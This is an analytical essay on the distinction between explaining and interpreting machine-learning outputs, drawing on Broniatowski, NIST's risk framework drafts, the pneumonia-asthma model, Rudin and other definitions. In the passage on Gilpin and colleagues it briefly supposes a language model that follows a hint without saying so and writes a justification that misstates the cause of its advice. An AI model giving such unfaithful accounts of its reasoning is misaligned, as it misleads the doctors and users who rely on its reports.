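Broniatowski's other worked example is an algorithm that recommends rejecting someone's application to rent a home. The explanation is that the algorithm uses a logistic regression with certain coefficients, and that the applicant's predicted probability of success is below the cut-off. The interpretation is that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history. The applicant needs no knowledge of machine learning to understand this, only some idea of why landlords care about past rent payments. In Broniatowski's view, the applicant can also learn from it that they should establish a rental history, though this is hard to do when landlords reject them for not having one.

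This example is less clear-cut than the antibiotic one, because somebody has to look at how the model works to know that the missing rental history was decisive. The interpretation also leaves out probability and severity. A landlord would want to know how often tenants without a history fail to pay and how much money is at stake. The applicant needs to know what to change, which is partly what rejection notices are for. The landlord and the applicant have different decisions to make, so they need different interpretations of the same output.

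The advice could also be wrong for a particular applicant. Broniatowski mentions reports of people whose applications failed because of errors in their records. Someone in that position may have paid rent for years and should get the record corrected.

### Four classifiers and their scores

Broniatowski uses hypothetical scores for four models that detect malicious accounts on a social media platform to show how experts use gist. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that a model labels correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious accounts that the model flags.

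| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.9% | 61.7% | 90.7% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| k-nearest neighbour | 83.4% | 63.7% | 52.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 56.3% | 89.7% | 26.7% |

A novice who ranked the models by accuracy would put Naive Bayes last, at 26.7%. An expert would notice that there are only two labels, so swapping the model's predictions would make it right 73.3% of the time. K-nearest neighbour has almost no predictive value, because its 52.4% accuracy is barely better than a coin flip. The novice would need background knowledge, as well as the exact numbers, to see this.

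Broniatowski then considers the functional purpose. The platform removes the accounts that the model flags, and he thinks removing an innocent user's account is much worse than missing a malicious one, so precision matters most. The support vector machine has perfect precision, but an expert would find this "too good to be true" and choose logistic regression.

The point about swapping labels holds, but the scores in the table are inconsistent. Broniatowski assumes that the classes are balanced, as they would be with 100 malicious accounts and 100 ordinary ones. With a recall of 89.7%, Naive Bayes would flag about 90 of the malicious accounts, and a precision of 56.3% means it would also flag about 70 of the ordinary ones. It would therefore classify about 90 malicious and 30 ordinary accounts correctly, an accuracy of about 60%. Other mixes of accounts give different accuracies, but none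 below about 53%, so the table's figure of 26.7% is impossible.

If the classes are balanced, the same calculation from precision and recall gives k-nearest neighbour an accuracy of about 76%, the same as logistic regression. The model that Broniatowski rejects as a coin flip would then be about as good as the one he chooses. "No better than a coin flip" is the kind of gist an expert would form, but here the other columns contradict it. Broniatowski also distrusts the perfect score, because such a score can arise when a model classifies very few cases correctly. But the model with that score catches 72% of the malicious accounts, so his reason applies only if there were few such accounts.

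### Whose meaning, and whose values?

If the same number means different things to different people, interpretability may seem to depend on users and not on models. *The development and testing of a brief ('gist-based') supplementary colorectal cancer screening* leaflet, which applies the theory to health information, describes gists as subjective and affected by a person's values, emotional state and general view of the world. A developer can't build all of these influences into a system.

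Broniatowski accepts much of this. He writes that designers must ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" and that no single measure will fit everyone. He would therefore define the measure relative to the skills and personality traits of an intended audience. Interpretability would then be like the readability of a textbook, which is a real property of the book but depends on whether the reader is ten or twenty. A test with one audience wouldn't show whether a system is interpretable to another. Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, found that people with better mathematical skills, and those more confident in their skills, rated the same system as more interpretable.

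It is harder to decide whose values should count when people disagree. The patient with weak immunity had a threshold of 5%, but that calculation ignored the resistant bacteria that needless prescriptions encourage. Suppose including this harm doubles H from 2 to 4 and leaves B at 38. The threshold rises to 4/42, or 9.5%, which is above 8.3%, so the decision changes back to not prescribing. Reyna describes this as a difference in perspective between clinicians, who focus on the individual patient, and public health experts, who look at the whole population.

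Broniatowski proposes eliciting values from users because values usually can't be extracted from data. That works for the doctor and the patient, but the people whom resistant bacteria will harm aren't users of the system, and nobody will have asked them what they value. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues point out that the values clinicians and patients use determine when treatment is justified. Someone has to choose whose values go into the calculation, and they can't derive that choice from psychology.

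Any rule for recommending treatment depends on values, even if its developers never considered them. Recommending treatment whenever the probability is above 50%, for example, is right only if H and B are equal. If a system displays its threshold and the assumptions behind it, a doctor can at least see the choice and disagree with it.

### What a simple category can hide

"Virtually nil" could describe a chance of one in a thousand, and Broniatowski uses it for chances of up to one in ten. If B is 13 times H for a patient, the threshold is about 7%. The two ends of his 5% to 10% range then lead to opposite decisions, and a doctor who sees only the words can't tell which decision is right.

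Showing the number alongside the label answers most of this objection, since a reader who distrusts the label can check the figure. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, advises intelligence analysts to give policymakers the gist in parallel with the precise details. *The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* describes a leaflet that did this in the single phrase "most people [98 out of 100]". Showing the figure doesn't help if it is unreliable, so a system should also report when its predictions are poorly calibrated for patients like the one in question.

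A label may still push people towards a more definite answer than the evidence supports. Gleaves and Broniatowski asked 205 online workers to use a software tool to judge whether a web link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Some also read a tutorial on what the tool's numbers meant. For one ambiguous link, the workers who had read the tutorial leaned further towards judging it part of a campaign, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence of this effect.

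### How well the psychology holds up

Much of the evidence for fuzzy-trace theory comes from people who helped develop it. Reyna co-wrote the study of cardiologists and has published with Broniatowski for years, and the two are now working together on ways to measure explainability and interpretability. The tutorial in the misinformation study helped users tell a coordinated link from an uncoordinated one. But it also told them which scores were suspicious, and the comparison group's tutorial did not, so the improvement may have come from that extra information rather than from gist.

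Michael DeKay, a psychologist at Ohio State University, tested fuzzy-trace theory against its rivals in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026). He used variants of a well-known problem in which 600 people are at risk from a disease. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to prefer the certain option when the wording is about lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Fuzzy-trace theory attributes this to categorical gists, in which saving some people is better than perhaps saving none, and "nobody dies" is better than "some people die".

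In DeKay's sample of 1,697 US adults, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices with the standard wording about gains and in 47.5% with the wording about losses. According to the theory, this difference should disappear when both options are described completely, for example as 200 people saved and 400 not saved, because the categorical comparisons then cancel out. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so the difference shrank but didn't disappear. DeKay tried three versions of the theory, and none could explain the remaining difference. A rival theory, based on how positive or negative the descriptions are, could do so after he adjusted it.

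All three versions predicted people's choices reasonably well overall, so DeKay's results do not refute fuzzy-trace theory. He credits the theory with introducing the idea of categorical representations, but he thinks theories of this kind should become less categorical. A designer should be similarly careful about assuming that users will reduce every probability to "some" or "none".

A much larger trial tested whether giving people the gist changes what they do. In *Reducing the socioeconomic gradient in uptake of the NHS bowel cancer screening programme* (2017), Smith, Wardle and colleagues randomised the screening invitations of 163,525 people in England. Everyone received the standard booklet, and about half also received a simple leaflet that gave the gist. In the leaflet group, 57.6% completed the screening test, compared with 57.3% of the others. In the most deprived areas, where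 the researchers had expected the leaflet to help most, the figures were 43.0% and 42.0%. Neither the overall difference nor the effect on inequality was statistically significant.

An earlier trial of the leaflet, with 964 adults, had found an effect on knowledge. The later trial didn't measure understanding, and because people received the leaflet along with the booklet, it couldn't show what the leaflet would do alone. Its result still suggests that designers can't count on clearer wording to change decisions, since collecting the samples is just as unpleasant for people who understand what the test is for.

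The psychology matters most for how to word an interpretation. The case for giving one depends much less on fuzzy-trace theory, because gist isn't a term in the formula for the action threshold. Even if the theory were wrong, a doctor looking at 8.3% would still need to know how bad an untreated infection could be for this patient.

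## Where the question "why" belongs, and whether either answer can do without the other

Suppose the doctor's screen shows a probability of 8.3% and a recommendation not to prescribe an antibiotic, and the doctor asks why. One answer gives the cause of the recommendation, which is that the patient's signs added up to a probability below the system's 20% cut-off. Another gives its justification, which is that an antibiotic would probably do this patient more harm than good.

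We can know what caused a system's advice and still lack a justification for it. If a developer had typed in a threshold of 50% instead of 20%, the system would advise against an antibiotic for an otherwise healthy patient at 30%. The cause would be clear, but the advice would be wrong. Advice can also be right by accident. A faulty system that advised against antibiotics for everyone would be right about the patient at 8.3%.

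When people account for their own actions, the two answers are often the same, because a person's reason for acting is usually also what made them act. Broniatowski mentions research in which expert tennis players tended to justify their moves by the goals of the game, while novices focused more on the mechanics. A logistic regression has no goals, so its designers or users have to supply the justification.

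Broniatowski uses "why" in both senses. He writes that an explanation of why a program classified a job applicant as ineligible refers to the program's implementation. But he also writes that members of the public "need to know why a system generated its result", meaning that they want to make sense of the output in terms that matter to them.

### The three questions in NIST's framework

According to NIST's 2023 framework for managing the risks of AI, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

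NIST uses "transparency" to mean how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. For the throat model, the answer to "what happened" is that someone entered the patient's signs and the system returned 8.3%. The answer to "how" is the sum in log-odds. What should count as the answer to "why" is less obvious.

Many computer scientists would answer the question "why" by describing how the prediction was produced. In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of methods for deep networks, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues write that explaining a network's processing answers the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" They compare such an explanation to a trace of the steps a program executed. In this usage, both "how" and "why" belong to explainability.

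NIST defines interpretability as the meaning of an output in light of the system's functional purpose. But its advice for improving poor interpretability is to communicate "a description of why an AI system made a particular prediction or recommendation". A developer could follow that advice by displaying SHAP scores. The doctor would then know that the cough lowered the estimate, but not whether 8.3% is low enough to send the patient home. For poor explainability, NIST advises describing how the system functions, which could lead the developer to build much the same screen.

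The advice makes more sense for recommendations than for predictions. Suppose the designers worked out the 20% threshold from the benefits and harms of treatment and built it into the system. The system then advised against the drug because 8.3% is below 20%, and below 20% the drug does more harm than good. That is a true account of what caused the recommendation, and it includes most of the justification. A prediction alone doesn't involve weighing benefits against harms, so someone who asks why the model predicted 8.3% can learn about weights and signs, and perhaps about the evidence that connects those signs with bacteria, but nothing about side effects. NIST could have avoided the ambiguity by asking for a description of what the output implies for the user's decision.

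### How the wording changed between drafts

NIST's earlier draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (October 2021), was clearer on this point. In it, the purpose of interpretability is to "fill a meaning deficit", whereas transparency fills a perceived deficit of information. NIST proposed to remedy poor interpretability by communicating the interpretation that the model's designers intended, although it called this an open area of research. It added that researchers could readily use psychometric tests to measure how many people held each interpretation. The question "why" came up under transparency, where it referred to the decisions developers made while building the system.

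NIST kept this remedy in the first full draft of the framework, in March 2022. A copy with comments from the technology consultancy Avanade shows that NIST had also added a warning that people often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Another organisation, RAII, commented that it had not come across NIST's meaning of interpretability and would put most of it under transparency, and it asked for examples. RAII's own checklist for AI systems had a single heading for both notions, covering communication about the outcome, notification, recourse, and a clear understanding of how the system reaches a decision.

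By the second draft, in August 2022, NIST had merged the two notions into one characteristic of trustworthy AI, "explainable and interpretable", though it still defined them separately. *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes the contrast between the mechanisms of an algorithm and the meaning of its output. NIST matched the pair to a single OECD principle, "explainability", in a table comparing the draft with other policy documents (copy annotated by Avanade, 2022).

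In the final version of January 2023, NIST replaced the designers' intended interpretation with the description of "why". It also dropped a sentence from the 2022 draft saying that interpretations usually refer to values and reflect simple categories. The new wording may have come from Broniatowski's remark about what users need to know, because NIST cites his report there, along with the one by Phillips and colleagues.

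The older remedy also had a weakness, because designers can intend the wrong meaning. The designers of a throat-infection app might intend any prediction below 20% to mean "no antibiotic needed", even for patients with weak immunity. But nobody could have mistaken that intended interpretation for a list of weights.

NIST may still change the text. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject, describes version 1.0 as under revision, and its one recent addition is an April 2026 concept note on AI in critical infrastructure. In August 2026, the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still described the new version as in progress. It also says that the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The passage on explainability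 and interpretability mentions none of these, so NIST doesn't need to rewrite it to follow that instruction.

### The argument that the two notions are distinct

Broniatowski argues that the two answers are distinct, even though people can use "why" to ask for either. His case rests largely on psychology, in particular on the claim that people form two kinds of mental representation at once. A simpler argument for the same conclusion has two premises and doesn't rely on psychology.

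1. One explanation can go with different meanings. At 8.3%, the otherwise healthy patient and the patient with weak immunity share an explanation, but only the patient with weak immunity should get the antibiotic.
2. One meaning can go with different explanations. Suppose a second model has no weights. It searches the hospital's records for the 120 past patients most like this one, finds that 10 of them had a bacterial infection, and reports 10/120, which is also 8.3%. If both models are well calibrated, the doctor should do the same thing whichever of them produced the figure.

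Neither answer determines the other. Two patients whose predictions have the same explanation may need different decisions, and a doctor who knows what a prediction of 8.3% implies for a patient cannot work out from that which model produced it.

A faithful explanation can't mention the patient's immune system, because the model never used that information. The difference between the two patients is a fact about them, not about the calculation. This answers someone who might object to the first premise by saying that a full explanation would mention the immune system.

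Broniatowski describes explanation and interpretation as different levels of abstraction of one system, which gives a general reason to accept the second premise. Engineers describe a complex machine in layers, each carrying out functions that the layer above specifies, and they can often replace one layer without disturbing the next. A programmer can write an application without knowing how a chip stores bits. Similarly, a hospital could replace the logistic regression with the search through past patients, and the doctor might never notice. However, Broniatowski adds that the programmer can ignore the chip only while it behaves as the layer above assumes. An overheating chip does not, and something similar can happen to a prediction.

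### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to estimate how likely patients with pneumonia were to die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. This would save money and would also be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with impaired immune systems.

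The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as being at higher risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

Their reason came from a different, less accurate model, trained on the same data, that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 AAAS conference abstract, the researchers asked the doctors on the project about this rule. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals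 usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and asthmatics probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. Their treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

The rule was therefore true of the data but dangerous to act on. A hospital that followed it would send asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept them alive. Some invented numbers illustrate how this affects what a prediction means. Suppose admission does more good than harm when a patient's risk of dying at home is above 5%.

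| | Patient without asthma | Patient with asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predicted risk of death | 3% | 3% |
| Care that similar patients received in the past | Ordinary | Intensive |
| Risk of death if sent home | 3% | 15% |
| **Right decision** | **Send home** | **Admit** |

The output and the threshold are the same for both patients, but the right decision is different. The model estimates the risk of death given the care that such patients usually received, while the doctor needs to know the risk if this patient goes home. These two risks happen to be the same for the patient without asthma but are very different for the patient with asthma. A calibration check on the hospital's records would not have uncovered the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records did have a low death rate.

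This case shows that a doctor who has a well-calibrated probability and the right threshold can't always ignore where the probability came from. The second premise still holds, because it claims only that one meaning *can* go with different explanations, and the two throat models show that it can.

Broniatowski, who also discusses the asthma rule, accepts that the explanation might help someone debug the model or decide whether to trust it, but thinks it may not give the user meaningful information for the treatment decision. He is right that "asthma lowers the score" doesn't by itself tell a doctor whom to admit. But deciding whether to trust the model is part of deciding how to treat an asthmatic patient. A doctor who learns that the 3% figure depends on intensive care should disregard it and probably admit the patient.

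### Distinct but not independent

The argument from two patients and two models shows that neither answer determines the other, but they can still be closely connected. For example, a person's height doesn't determine their weight, but it is useful evidence about it. NIST takes a similar view in its 2023 framework, calling transparency, explainability and interpretability "distinct characteristics that support each other".

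The asthma case shows how an interpretation can need an explanation. A correct interpretation for the asthmatic patient might read: "The risk of death is about 3% with intensive care. The model cannot estimate the risk at home." The doctor could act on this without seeing the model's rules or weights. But whoever wrote it would first have needed an explanation of what the model had learned about asthma, and would then have had to ask doctors how the pattern arose.

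This division of labour covers only the problems someone has found. The researchers in the 1990s knew several ways to remove the asthma problem from the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They went ahead with readable models such as logistic regression instead. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

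Later work suggests their worry about further problems was reasonable. Two decades afterwards, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and a person can inspect each as a graph. It again learned that asthma lowers the risk, as do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained the two new patterns too, and they recommended investigating before removing or redrawing those graphs. On this dataset the readable model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843.

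How much an interpretation depends on an explanation also varies with what the model predicts. Treatment partly determines whether a pneumonia patient dies, so the records mix the effects of the illness with the effects of the care. But what a doctor prescribes after seeing a throat infection doesn't change whether it was bacterial. When treatment can't affect what is being predicted, a good record on new cases gives users much better grounds for taking the prediction at face value. A good record is still no guarantee, since a classifier that identifies wolves by the snow around them can do well on many new photos and then fail on a wolf standing on grass.

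The dependence also runs the other way. The asthma rule was easy to read, but only someone who knew that asthma is dangerous would have questioned it. A programmer with no medical knowledge could have read all the rules, understood how they produced every prediction, and approved the model for use. Broniatowski points out that readable models in general rely on the reader to know, for instance, that a history of asthma shouldn't go with a lower risk.

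### Three other ways to divide the questions

Gilpin and colleagues distinguish two questions, "why" and "why-should". They don't define them formally, but a natural reading is that "why" asks what produced an output and "why-should" asks what would make it the right one. For the throat model, "why" leads to the signs and weights, and "why-should" leads to the harms of the drug and the illness. NIST uses a single "why", which obscures this distinction. However, Gilpin and colleagues derive requirements for explainability from both questions, so their terms don't match Broniatowski's.

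They draw a different contrast between interpretability and explainability. A description of a system's internals is interpretable if people can understand it, and complete if it is accurate enough to predict what the system will do in many situations. Explainability requires both. Printing all of a neural network's parameters and operations describes it completely, but ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on a single picture. The simplest descriptions often predict little. Broniatowski would place this trade-off inside explainability, because a description of the internals can be simple and accurate without indicating what to do.

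Gilpin and colleagues also see a danger in answering "why" with a justification alone. Some systems try to build trust by offering reasons that admittedly don't represent the process behind the output. A language model that followed a hint without mentioning it might still write a medically sound paragraph that justifies its advice but misstates the cause. Gilpin and colleagues consider it "fundamentally unethical" to simplify a description to increase trust when users can't understand the limits of the simplification. A system should therefore not present a justification as a report of its own workings.

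In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Zednik (2019) adopts four questions that David Marr used in the 1980s to organise the study of vision and other kinds of information processing. Zednik matches each question to the people who most need an answer. His example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone, but the scheme also fits the throat model.

| Question | Who mainly asks it | Answer for the throat model |
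|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Operators, who enter data and receive outputs | It turns four yes-or-no signs into a probability |
| Why does it do that? | Decision-makers, auditors, and the people whom the data or the decisions concern | In the patients it was trained on, these signs went with bacterial or viral infections |
| How does it do it? | Developers | It adds weights and applies the logistic function |
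| Where does it do it? | Developers, especially of hardware | On a particular server in the hospital |

Zednik uses "why" to ask what regularity in the world the system's behaviour corresponds to, not what caused a single output or what would fully justify acting on it. People answer "why" by "looking out" at the environment where the system learned or works, whereas they can answer "how" and "where" only by looking inside the system. When the lending system returns 0.794, the bank employee who decides on the loan has to know that this figure indicates a high financial risk.

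Zednik's question is close to what Broniatowski calls interpretation, but answering it only establishes what the number represents in the world. An employee who knows that 0.794 means high risk still doesn't know how much the bank would lose, or the risk threshold above which it should refuse. The employee needs that threshold to get from the number to a decision.

Zednik's account describes the asthma problem precisely. It mentions both the environment in which a system learns and the one in which people deploy it, and these differed in the pneumonia project. Asthma went with a lower risk of death among patients whom hospitals had already treated, but not among people who had just arrived and whose care was still undecided. There was a good answer to why the rule held in the first environment, but relying on it in the second could have killed patients.

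Zednik's scheme also makes it harder to assign "why" to interpretability alone. He argues that heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a classification, can answer "why" as well as "what". His example is a probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones because the photographs of enemy tanks all had cloudy skies. A heatmap would have highlighted the clouds. Heatmaps are a form of feature attribution, and so count as explanations in Broniatowski's sense. In this case, then, an explanation would have revealed that the output meant "cloudy sky" rather than "enemy tank".

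Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, disagree with Broniatowski about what people interpret. In their view, people interpret an explanation to get another one that is easier to understand. They argue that neural networks are already explainable, because a complex explanation is still an explanation, even if its complexity makes it harder to understand. Understanding also depends partly on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not.

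Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies breast tissue and an explanation of it that refers to a variable *v*. A reader who doesn't know what *v* stands for will understand little of the explanation. Replacing *v* throughout with "radiologically white tissue" produces a new explanation that a radiologist can follow. They call this a total interpretation, because every part of the explanation changes, including the statement of what it explains. In a partial interpretation, some part stays fixed, as when a mathematician finds a shorter proof of the same theorem from the same premises. On this account, LIME is a method of interpretation.

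NIST's framework covers much the same activity under explainability, where it recommends fitting the description of how a system works to the user's role, knowledge and skill. To that extent the disagreement is about words. It is substantive when a user has an output but no explanation, like the driver who takes the "check engine" light to mean a trip to the mechanic. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that this use of "interpret" is derivative, as they say of interpreting data or a phenomenon. But then their theory leaves out the use that matters most to drivers, and to doctors looking at a figure of 8.3%. Broniatowski's account is broader, because he holds that people can interpret a description of a model as well as its output. The doctors interpreted such a description when they worked out why the asthma rule was true and why it was dangerous.

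## How researchers use the two words

Many researchers besides Erasmus and colleagues use "explain" and "interpret" differently from Broniatowski. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions from 12 earlier works on explanation and on explainable AI (XAI). Biran and Cotton define interpretation as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Dam and colleagues define explanation in almost the same way, as the degree to which an observer can understand the reasons behind a decision.

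### Two words for one notion

Many researchers see no need to distinguish the two terms. The computer scientist Tim Miller, who introduced the field to research on how people explain things to each other, treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, and so does Molnar. Both want to know whether a person can understand why a model made a decision. Miller uses "explanation" for one way of giving a person that understanding, which they could also get by reading a simple model.

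Other researchers distinguish the two words but don't keep to the distinction. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) survey methods for everything from linear models to large language models. They call a model interpretable if how it makes predictions is obvious from its structure. They define explainability as the ability of a model, or of a stand-in for it, to describe what informs the model's decisions, for instance in logical rules or answers to questions. They say that nobody disputes the rough meaning of the words and that they will use them "loosely and interchangeably".

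Using the two words inconsistently does little harm in a survey of methods, where it hardly matters which one covers SHAP. The choice matters more when one person asks for an interpretable or explainable model and another has to build it. Researchers also dispute the rough meaning of the words, which matters a good deal to some of them.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the two words for rival ways of building a system. In her usage, an interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or keeps it consistent with what people know about the subject. It is often small enough for a person to see how all its features work together. An explanation is a second model built afterwards to imitate a black box. The throat model is therefore interpretable, while a neural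 network paired with LIME is only explainable.

Rudin doesn't think interpretability can have a single definition, because what helps people understand a model varies with the subject. She is much firmer about explanations, which she says "must be wrong". Her argument has three steps:

1. If the second model matched the black box completely, it would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the black box.
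2. An explanation of a model that people do need must therefore differ from it somewhere.
3. Users can't tell whether the explanation in front of them is one of the wrong ones, so they can't fully trust it, or the black box either.

Rudin gives the example of a second model that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. The real share of wrong explanations could be higher because, as she points out, a second model can produce the same output as the first from completely different features.

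Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, which such programs do use, so someone could fit a second model that matches the scores well, conclude from it that a defendant got a high score "because they are black", and be wrong about how COMPAS calculated the score. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

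COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain an error. (If the errors are independent, the figure is 73%.) The score leaves out how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to consider that separately but may not know it is missing. With a readable model, the judge could see the omission. The throat model also leaves out the patient's immune system, but a doctor who can see its four features may notice.

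This is as close as Rudin comes to discussing what an output means for a decision. She has no word for that meaning, and a model can be interpretable in her sense without conveying it. A judge could follow every step of a short list of rules and still not know how high the risk must be to justify keeping someone in jail.

The argument matters in practice only if readable models are nearly as accurate as opaque ones, and Rudin says they usually are when the data consist of meaningful features. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and reading the models and correcting the data helped more than the choice of algorithm. DARPA's call for proposals for its explainability programme included a graph suggesting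 a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but she points out that the graph had no numbers on its axes and was not based on data. Mumuni and Mumuni include a similar graph in their survey but note that simple models are competitive on simpler problems.

### Replies to the case against explanations

A common reply is that a good readable model isn't always available. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review of methods for genetic data, objects that many interesting problems are too complex for such models. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) welcome simple models where people can build them, but consider them hard to build for text and images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage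 in computer vision, although she thinks researchers can make parts of such models interpretable without losing accuracy.

*(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) challenges her claim that explanations must be wrong, which that reply doesn't address. Sokol and Vogt argue that some explanations made after training are true but incomplete. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes a change to the input that would change the output. "With pus on the tonsils, the estimate would have been 29%" is exactly right about the throat model, although it leaves out most of the calculation. Such a statement can be just as exact about a neural network, because anyone with access can rerun the network with the changed input.

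Rudin's argument therefore applies to explanations as she defines them, second models meant to reproduce the first, but not to every true statement about a black box. This objection doesn't undermine her preference for readable models, because the weights of a logistic regression show what it will predict for the next patient, while a few true counterfactuals about one patient don't show what a network will predict for the next.

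Sokol and Vogt also deny that seeing a model is enough to understand it. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, can be fully visible but too large to follow. People can also misread a tree when looking at all of it. Sokol and Vogt cite a finding by Bell and colleagues that people asked to name the most important feature tend to choose the one at the top of the tree, which isn't always correct.

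Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, broadly accepts Rudin's definitions but not the idea that one must choose between interpretability and explainability. A readable model doesn't directly show everything people want to know, such as which training cases influenced it most or what a rejected applicant would have to change. Explanation methods can supply this information, and users can check it when the model is readable. For example, the SHAP scores for the throat model add a comparison with the average patient, and anyone can verify them from the weights.

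### A passive property and an active one

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 works and complained that the "interchangeable misuse" of the two words was keeping researchers from finding common ground. They treat interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one that covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. They add that explainability always depends on an audience, because details that make a model clear to an engineer may not help a patient. On this view, the throat model is interpretable because it is short. It would also be explainable if its software printed each sign's contribution for every patient.

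*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, adopts this pair, which resembles Rudin's but can classify the same system differently. Suppose an image classifier classifies a new scan by comparing it with typical past cases, and displays those cases with its answer. The review counts this as explainability, which can be built into a model. Rudin would probably call the classifier interpretable, since she accepts reasoning from past cases as one form an interpretable model can take.

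Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't keep to their distinction between passive interpretability and active explainability. In a glossary just after it, they define interpretability as the ability to explain something or convey its meaning in words people can follow, but an ability to explain is hard to regard as passive. "Meaning" might refer to what an output implies for a decision, but they don't specify what it is the meaning of.

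### Whether an explanation suits its audience

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, quote that definition beside two others to show that researchers don't agree. They reviewed 58 papers on the field's open problems and propose their own definitions of both words. Explainability gives an audience insights that meet a need, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience already knows. By these definitions, the SHAP scores for the throat model would be more interpretable to a statistician than to most patients.

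Saeed and Omlin would ask, among other questions about interpretability, whether the audience can reason from the explanation to support a decision. This is close to NIST's usage, but for Saeed and Omlin the explanation has to make sense. Their test could not be applied to a screen that displayed only "an antibiotic would probably do this patient more harm than good", because the screen would contain no explanation of the model.

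Palacio and colleagues define explaining as describing facts about a model in a way that helps people understand it, and interpretation as assigning meaning to that explanation. Their example is a picture of a chicken with coloured patches showing which pixels mattered most to the prediction. People first have to agree which colour means a high score. They can then take high scores on the beak as a sign that the model recognises chickens in a sensible way.

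In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging, Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026) come closer to Broniatowski's view. They class a map of the regions that influenced a diagnosis as explainability, and a clinician's use of that map to understand a tumour as interpretation. They say that people interpret outputs as well as explanations, and that interpretation should lead to "actionable insights". But they treat interpretation as something the user does, whereas Broniatowski wants to measure how well a system conveys its meaning to a given audience.

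*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) defines seven terms for models that analyse images of tissue. One is "causability", a similar idea taken from Holzinger and colleagues. The term describes whether an explanation helps a pathologist reach a useful causal understanding that fits established medical knowledge. An explanation that highlights the edge of the slide has low causability, even if the edge did determine the model's prediction.

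Innani and colleagues' other definitions are broad. A neural network can be interpretable if a pathologist can inspect its output, such as an outline of every cell nucleus, so some systems that Rudin calls black boxes would qualify. They also count a well-calibrated probability shown with a diagnosis as explainability. By that standard, 8.3% would be a kind of explanation, although it doesn't show how the model reached it.

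### Interpretability as the study of mechanisms

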